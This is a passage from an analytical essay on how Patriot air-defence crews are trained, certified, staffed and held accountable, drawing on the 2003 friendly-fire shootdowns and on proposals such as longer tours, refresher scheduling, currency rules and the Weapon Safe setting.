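Hawley reasonably claims that a poorly trained crew leaves an automated system "de facto" fully automated. If a crew never recognises a false classification, it never overrules one for that reason. In automatic mode, the system then fires as it would with no crew. In semi-automatic mode, someone still presses the switch, but the computer has in effect chosen the target.

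Taken literally, though, the claim is too strong, because a poorly prepared crew can still change what happens. In the F/A-18 case, the tactical director's order to ready the launchers did harm by removing a safeguard that other people had put in place. The next day, officers of the battery that had fired ignored 15 apparent missiles. The claim is most convincing for the narrower task of spotting a wrong label.

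Hawley no longer knows what "adequately trained" means for someone supervising a nearly autonomous weapon. He thinks it is in many respects unreasonable to expect reliable supervisory control. If no amount of training is adequate, every such system is fully automated in practice and a better certificate would change nothing. But he also argues that safe use requires high expertise, and Hawley and Mares write that training can reduce the risk but not eliminate it. On that view, a certificate is evidence that the risk is lower, but it does not guarantee that the crew will judge well.

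In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), a study of air defence systems, the political scientists Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts argue that decades of added automation have reduced operators to a minimal role, and that governments have come to treat this as normal human control. In their view, an operator needs to know how the system selects targets and where it fails, understand the situation, and be able to scrutinise the system's choices.

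Those requirements resemble the conditions for trusting a certificate. Bode and Watts also argue that if every air force and army accepts a passive operator as sufficient, the certification standard will gradually fall to that level. Their support for Hawley is only partly independent, because they draw on his account of Patriot.

Batteries report how many certified crews they have, so a commander gets credit for a second novice crew but little for turning an existing crew into experts. This weakens the argument that certification was only meant to be a minimum standard. The battalion's programme does support that argument, since it goes on to Table XII and continues training throughout the posting.

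Another reply is that commanders remain responsible. Nguyen and Horowitz note in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that the 2026 memorandum places accountability for AI within the military chain of command, not with outside regulators. This reply has merit, because a commander who studies how the system fails and then chooses automatic mode in a sector with no civil flights has exercised judgment, even if the crew later has no time to. The American directive refers to commanders as well as operators, and British policy expressly allows control through limits set in advance.

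However, a commander can be fully responsible for an engagement without knowing that the radar is producing false tracks. Judgments made in advance also depend on accurate assumptions about the system, the air traffic and the crew, and the commander may know nothing about the crew except that a status report lists it as certified.

When many ballistic missiles arrive together, a crew cannot deliberate over each one. Hawley accepts that a high level of automation is clearly necessary in such attacks, and warns that operators who trust the system too little may prevent it from working as intended. For these attacks, a certificate can reasonably require only that the crew know when to use automatic mode, watch for signs of failure and know how to stop firing.

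Crews need to act fast in a mass attack, but neither of the friendly aircraft lost in 2003 was shot down during one, so a test should include cases like these too. A crew has to recognise which situation it is in before it can decide how far to trust the machine.

### Who answers for a mistaken shot

The 2003 inquiries handled individual responsibility inconsistently. US Central Command found no negligence in the Tornado case. In the F/A-18 case, an Army board recommended that the tactical director receive a general officer reprimand, which can end a career, for failing to terminate the engagement.

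Hawley thought the reprimand unwarranted. In his view, the command climate and a widespread belief in the system's reliability had reinforced what the crews learned in training. If he is right, much of the responsibility belongs to the people who set the training standard and told crews to trust the system. The tactical director would still bear some, because a person in that senior operating post could reasonably be expected to know that a battery in automatic mode would fire when its launchers came to ready.

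A certificate affects where blame falls. If an uncertified crew shoots down a friendly aircraft, the commander who put it on shift is plainly at fault. If the crew is certified, the commander can point to the certificate, and attention moves to the operators, who were officially competent. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a system over which they had little control.

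After the *Gettysburg* shootdown in 2024, the Navy spread responsibility more widely, from the captain and watchstanders up to the fleet commander, Vice Admiral Wikoff, who admitted that he had failed to assess the strike group's combined risks. That failure matters to certification because a ship can have qualified watchstanders and still be unready to work with a carrier it has hardly sailed with.

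The senior commander's admission shows that someone could have decided not to let a ship with so little recent practice run the group's air defence. An admission is not the same as discipline, though, and the Navy removed the names of those responsible from the report it released.

Turnover also makes it harder to hold anyone to account. The military took more than 20 months to release even a summary of its F/A-18 investigation. If tours last 24 months and arrivals are evenly spread, at least 83% of the people serving in a unit on the night of a shootdown would have left by then. The officers who certified the crew would probably have left too, and their successors would be certifying new crews.

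## Staffing rules and refresher training that could keep crews competent

An army can keep skilled people in the cabin for longer, bring them back later, or restore their skills with practice. Each option takes people or time from a force that is short of both. Most of the evidence for these options comes from outside air defence.

### Longer tours

A longer tour gives the Army more useful months from each operator it trains. A soldier can take six months to reach the entry-level crew standard, so a battery that needs three certified crews at all times has to carry more than three. If training takes six months and every tour lasts T months, the battery needs enough people for 3 × T/(T − 6) crews. That is 6 crews with 12-month tours, 4 with 24-month tours and 3.6 with 36-month tours.

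Most of the saving therefore comes from ending one-year tours. Lengthening tours from 12 to 24 months frees a third of the people, while going from 24 to 36 frees only a tenth. In South Korea, two-year tours would mean housing more families or asking soldiers to live apart from them for that long.

The promotion system works against longer tours. A lieutenant who spends three years in a crew has less time for the staff and leadership posts that promotion boards look for. Sergeants also need courses and time as platoon sergeants to be promoted. Unless the Army counts console time towards promotion, longer tours will hurt the careers of the operators the Army most wants to keep.

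Deployments can also break up crews in the units that stay behind, because the quickest way to fill a battalion that is short of people before it leaves is to take them from those units.

### Keeping crews together: the COHORT experiment

The US Army tried keeping soldiers together on a large scale in the 1980s. Under its COHORT programme (Cohesion, Operational Readiness, and Training), it formed companies from recruits who had trained together, kept each company together for three years, and then dissolved it. The Army assigned each company extra soldiers to cover losses and stopped other units from taking its people.

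Researchers from the Walter Reed Army Institute of Research surveyed these companies and compared them with ordinary ones. In *Unit Manning System*, Vaitkus (1994) reanalysed five of the surveys, carried out between 1983 and 1986. In the first, 55% of junior soldiers in COHORT companies agreed that people in their company felt very close to each other, compared with 25% in ordinary companies from the same battalions. COHORT soldiers reported closer bonds in every survey, but they did not consistently report more confidence in their leaders, training or weapons.

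It is unknown whether they also fought better. *Forging the Sword* (Towell, 2004), a review of the programme for a Washington think tank, found no hard evidence that COHORT units reached a higher standard, partly because the Army had not scored group exercises in a way that allowed comparison. Many battalion commanders thought COHORT units did reach a higher standard. One complained about his COHORT company's barracks and uniforms but said it was always the first to move out on an alert. Towell also cites an analysis of 49 studies in which success seemed to make groups closer, rather than closeness making them successful.

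Several of COHORT's problems would recur in a Patriot unit:

- The programme kept junior soldiers in place, but officers rotated as before and sergeants were only partly stabilised.
- It did not limit moves inside a unit. A small Army study found about 2.7 internal moves for every move in or out.
- Soldiers who had mastered a drill wanted harder training, and some of their leaders had nothing harder to teach.
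- Many senior sergeants had not chosen the posting and feared that it would cost them courses or promotion. Some asked the researchers to help them get out.

To create each COHORT unit, the Army also had to pull experienced officers and sergeants out of several existing ones. "We appeared to be destroying cohesion in order to create it," said Lieutenant General Robert Elton, a former Army personnel chief. COHORT never covered more than about 10% of the force, and the Army suspended it in 1995.

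An earlier scheme, Gyroscope, moved whole divisions between the United States and West Germany from 1955 to 1959. According to *History of Attempts*, an Army table of such schemes, morale rose, but so did costs, and combat effectiveness varied too much between the start, middle and end of a tour.

A three-person crew is much easier to keep together than a company or a division. A battery could form one crew a year and keep each together for three years, so that its crews never all start or finish at the same time. The officer would have to stay as well. If the Army kept only the two enlisted members in place and lieutenants still served 18-month tours, the chance that all three were still together six months after certifying would rise from about 30% to 67%. Keeping the lieutenant too would raise it close to 100%, apart from illness and other unplanned losses.

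### Bringing experts back to the console

Army practice already allows a warrant officer to sit in the tactical control officer's seat, so no new rule is needed to put one there. But finding enough of them would be difficult. According to Trevithick, each Patriot battalion has three to five firing batteries. With three crews per battery, fifteen battalions would need 135 to 225 warrant officers to put one in every crew. The Army draws its warrant officers from sergeants with years of service, so it could not produce that many quickly.

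Putting a warrant officer in each battery as a full-time trainer would be less demanding, requiring between 45 and 75 in total. Graves and colleagues found that batteries had no official trainer's post. Commanders gave the work to a lieutenant or sergeant as an additional duty, often with little preparation, and none of the trainers the researchers encountered was a warrant officer.

The Army already borrows warrant officers and sergeants, hand-picked from the battalions, to join the small permanent staff that certifies battalions before they deploy. Contractors run the team's simulators, and when Graves and colleagues visited, all of these contractors were retired Patriot warrant officers or senior sergeants. Retirees are a useful source of expertise because the Army doesn't need to move them every two years, though their knowledge goes out of date unless they keep up with new software and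 threats.

Another approach is to keep operators within the same family of units throughout their careers. Alongside COHORT, the Army planned to group battalions of the same type, including air defence, into regiments. Career soldiers would serve in their regiment's battalions except when away at school, recruiting or in similar posts. Expert operators would then return to familiar colleagues, but might not be assigned to operate the system again.

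### Paying people to stay

An ordinary re-enlistment bonus keeps people in the Army but not in a crew, so a monthly payment for certified operators who remain in crew posts would fit better. At an assumed $450 a month, paying all three members of every crew in 15 battalions would cost between $2.2 million and $3.6 million a year, less than the price of one of the newest Patriot interceptors (about $4 million). The payment would need to come with a fixed tour, because it would have no effect if the personnel system ordered the operator to move. It might also keep weak operators in place unless they had to pass a demanding test to receive it. No published trial shows how many Patriot operators would stay for that amount.

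### Four more battalions

In July 2025 General Mingus said the Army planned to add a 16th, 17th and 18th Patriot battalion, plus one for Guam, but gave no timetable. The increase should ease deployments. At the Pentagon's minimum ratio of two days at home for each day away, a third of the force can be deployed at any time. That was 4.7 of the 14 battalions available in 2025, and would be six of 18 after the expansion, not counting the one that will stay in Guam. But commanders could easily absorb the extra capacity by asking for more units.

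The new battalions will also need between 36 and 60 cabin crews, if each battery has three. Recruits can fill the junior posts, but the leaders must come from existing units, as they did with COHORT. If 40% of operators have 15 months or more in post, as in the Fort Bragg sample, spreading them over 19 battalions at once would reduce the share to about 32%. Forming the battalions one at a time, several years apart, would give the Army time to develop replacements.

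New equipment might reduce the demand for whole battalions. Mingus said that a new radar and command network would let the existing 15 battalions do the work of about 30, because units could split up and spread out. But crews will have to learn the new system while they are still deploying with the old one. The Army is also forming battalions with a smaller missile system, Enduring Shield, which could take over some of Patriot's work. Those battalions will probably compete with Patriot for experienced air defenders.

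### The 14W specialty

In April 2026 the Army created a new enlisted specialty, 14W, and press accounts disagree about its effect on the existing ones. 14E soldiers operate Patriot's fire control equipment and 14T soldiers look after its launchers. Military Times quoted an Army spokesman as saying that the Army would create 14W by merging the two.

The U.S. Army's *Establishment of Military Occupational Specialty (MOS) 14W* (2026) describes the new soldier as a "systems repairer" who will find faults and repair, service and inspect equipment. The job covers Patriot, the longer-range THAAD missile defence system and several kinds of unit that defend against drones, rockets and aircraft. The announcement includes no console work and does not describe a merger of operator and maintainer jobs. However, the Army claims that 14W will serve commanders better than "disparate operator and maintainer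 skillsets", which may explain the reports of a merger.

Colonel Angela Chipman, who oversees Army retention, told Task & Purpose that 14E and 14T were "absolutely staying put" for the foreseeable future, though slightly smaller. The Army wanted about 300 soldiers in 14W, a mix of new recruits and volunteers from the other two specialties. A July recruiting video, *MOS 14U Air Defense Artillery (ADA) Recruit* (Coyer, 2026), still listed 14E and 14T among the jobs open to new air defenders. So 14W adds to the existing specialties for now, though a full merger remains possible.

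Small Wars Journal's *US Army Announces Job Specialty Changes Affecting Air Defense* (2026) assumes that job specialties will merge and warns that each cross-trained soldier will carry "double the cognitive workload". It compares the change to asking a software engineer to learn a mechanical engineer's job, since fire control is mostly computer work and launchers are mostly mechanical. It also cites burnout as a risk and expresses doubt that crews in the Middle East have time to retrain without weakening the defence.

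Small Wars Journal also identifies possible long-term benefits, citing the Army's drone units, which are merging their operators and repairers. This makes sense because one soldier can fly and maintain a small drone, whereas the larger drones that small ones replaced needed specialists. Patriot and THAAD are closer to the larger drones in their need for specialists.

If 14E survives, the warning applies mainly to the 300 or so soldiers in 14W, who must learn to repair many systems. Operators might benefit, because having dedicated repairers in a battery could give them more time for air battles. But volunteers may come from any grade from private first class to sergeant first class, so some units will lose experienced operators to repair work.

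### Which refreshers work

Rereading the manual is the easiest refresher to arrange and probably one of the least effective. In 2006 the psychologists Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke had students read short passages and then either reread them or write down what they remembered. After five minutes, the students who had reread the passages recalled 81% of the material and those who had tested themselves recalled 75%. After a week, the figures were 42% and 56%. A short quiz on what happens when a launcher comes to ready in automatic mode would therefore probably help crews more than rereading the procedure.

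How often people practise also matters. In a Canadian trial of resuscitation training for hospital staff, published in 2019, 58% of those who practised monthly performed it excellently after a year, compared with 26% of those who practised every three months, 21% every six months and 15% once a year. Resuscitation is a physical routine, though, so the best interval for judging tracks could be different.

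Patriot crews get their most intensive practice just before a deployment. In the certification exercises that Graves and colleagues observed, crews fought three or four simulated battles a day, each lasting 20 to 45 minutes and followed by a review. Simulation operators added surprises at short notice. At the observed rates, a crew could fight up to 40 battles in ten days and face about 20 situations that needed real judgment. This is excellent practice, but the skills start to fade as the crew leaves for a quiet year on watch.

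Crews abroad need training they can do without taking the control station off alert. One candidate is the desktop trainer that Graves and colleagues built. Its battles take place in an invented conflict in the southeastern United States, so it contains no classified information. The researchers concluded that teaching this kind of judgment may not require an exact copy of the system. The evidence that the trainer works is limited to soldiers' ratings of their own improvement and their scores during the session.

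#### The deliberate-practice trial

Hawley's team tested a more demanding approach. Staff at a facility that connected Patriot units to the wider air defence network often told the team that crews needed extensive remedial training before they could use the facility. Training fell short in the middle of the sequence, which units ran on the simulator built into their own equipment.

The team and the Air Defense School assembled separate training equipment, new lessons and expert operators as instructors, and used deliberate practice to train soldiers from an operational Patriot unit. The trial was meant to show what such training would look like, how well it worked and how soldiers received it. Hawley reports in the Armed Forces Journal that the results were positive on every count.

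Units could later acquire the equipment, but the Army did little to adopt the teaching method, which the team considered more important. This may be partly because expert instructors are scarce and equipment is easier to buy. The published account is also weak evidence for reorganising training, because it comes from the people who designed the trial and includes no scores, comparison group or later test of what the soldiers retained.

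### Scheduling practice from an operator's own results

The Army's older prediction method rates a task and gives every soldier the same refresher date. Newer models use each person's own record. One of them, the US Air Force Research Laboratory's Predictive Performance Equation, uses the dates and scores of someone's past practice sessions to estimate how quickly that person learns and forgets, and predicts when the score will fall below a chosen standard. In the model, practice spread over time also slows later forgetting, an effect psychologists have found in many kinds of learning.

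The forgetting curve introduced earlier can show how such a schedule works. If P₀ is the score after training and S is the lowest safe score, the time until a refresher is due is:

t = ((P₀/S)^(1/c) − 1)/b

With P₀ = 100, S = 80, b = 1 and c = 0.34, t is 0.93 months, or about four weeks. If each refresher returns the operator's score to 100 and halves b, slowing forgetting, the next gaps are 8, 16 and 32 weeks, and the refreshers fall in weeks 4, 12, 28 and 60. If refreshers restore the score but do not slow forgetting, the operator needs one every four weeks, or about 12 in the first year instead of three. Nobody has measured which assumption is closer for Patriot operators.

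A test after four weeks would let the trainer adjust b for each person.

| Score in week 4 | Estimated b | Weeks until the score reaches 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0.39 | 10 |
| 80 | 1.0 | 4 |
| 70 | 2.0 | 2 |

The first operator could have waited until week 10 to practise, but the third was below standard by week 2 and should practise sooner next time. A single test is noisy, so a trainer would want several before trusting these intervals.

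The refresher schedule takes little time if each session is short. Three half-day sessions a year for each of three crews take 4.5 crew-days in total, and 12 sessions each take 18. Scoring is harder, because a computer can mark a launcher drill, but a person has to write new false tracks and judge how the operator handled them. Each skill also needs its own schedule.

### Currency rules

American law requires pilots to stay in practice. To carry passengers, a pilot must have made three take-offs and three landings in the previous 90 days. To fly by instruments, a pilot must, in the previous six months, have flown six instrument approaches and practised holding patterns and tracking a course. A pilot who misses the instrument requirement has another six months to make up the practice, and after that must pass a check with an examiner or instructor.

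An air defence version could have the same two steps. An operator who had not handled a set number of misleading tracks in the simulator in the past 90 days would serve only beside someone who had. After six months without that practice, the operator would have to pass a test. The rule would also cover a sergeant who returns to a crew after a year elsewhere.

A currency rule preserves only the skills it lists. The airline pilots in Casner's experiment flew regularly but did badly at the navigation tasks they no longer practised. A Patriot rule that counted hours at the console would have the same defect, because operators on deployment would meet it by working their normal shifts. If half a battery's operators fell out of currency during a crisis, the commander would need the power to waive the rule, but would also have to report each waiver so that higher command knew about the gap.

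### Limiting what a crew may do

The modes a crew may use could also depend on its proven skill. Similarly, a US airline captain with fewer than 100 hours in command of an aircraft type needs better visibility and a higher cloud base to land than an experienced one does. In Patriot training, graded levels keep soldiers from attempting air battle tasks beyond their ability.

Under such a rule, a newly certified crew might use only semi-automatic mode unless battalion ordered otherwise. The rule would prevent some unauthorised shots, but a mass missile attack could come while a novice crew is on duty, and a crew approving each shot could be too slow. Commanders would probably gain more by placing their newest crews where few friendly aircraft fly or where a neighbouring battery covers the same sector. A battalion defending scattered bases may not have that choice.

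### Weapon Safe

After the 2003 shootdowns, the Army added a setting, Weapon Safe, that stops the system from engaging a track until an operator explicitly consents. Hawley writes that it has the same effect as keeping launchers on standby, the safeguard that failed in the F/A-18 case, but without the drawback, because the launchers can stay ready. He calls it a step back from fully automated operation.

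The Weapon Safe setting would probably have prevented the launch that killed Lieutenant White, unless someone had then consented to it. It would have been much less likely to save the Tornado, because the missile crew believed the label and decided to fire. In the formula E = N × m × f, the setting leaves m, the chance of a false threat, unchanged. It lowers f, the chance that the crew fires at one, only if the crew knows how to check the track and uses the time to do so.

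The crew may also run out of time. If 12 missiles arrive within two minutes, a crew that has to consent to each engagement has ten seconds per missile. In such an attack the crew may have good reason to turn Weapon Safe off, and must then remember that it is off.

Hawley's team was mildly surprised by how much extra training its design changes required. Each change altered how crews used the system. Weapon Safe is one more setting for an operator to understand, practise and remember. A crew that wrongly believes Weapon Safe is on could fire by accident.
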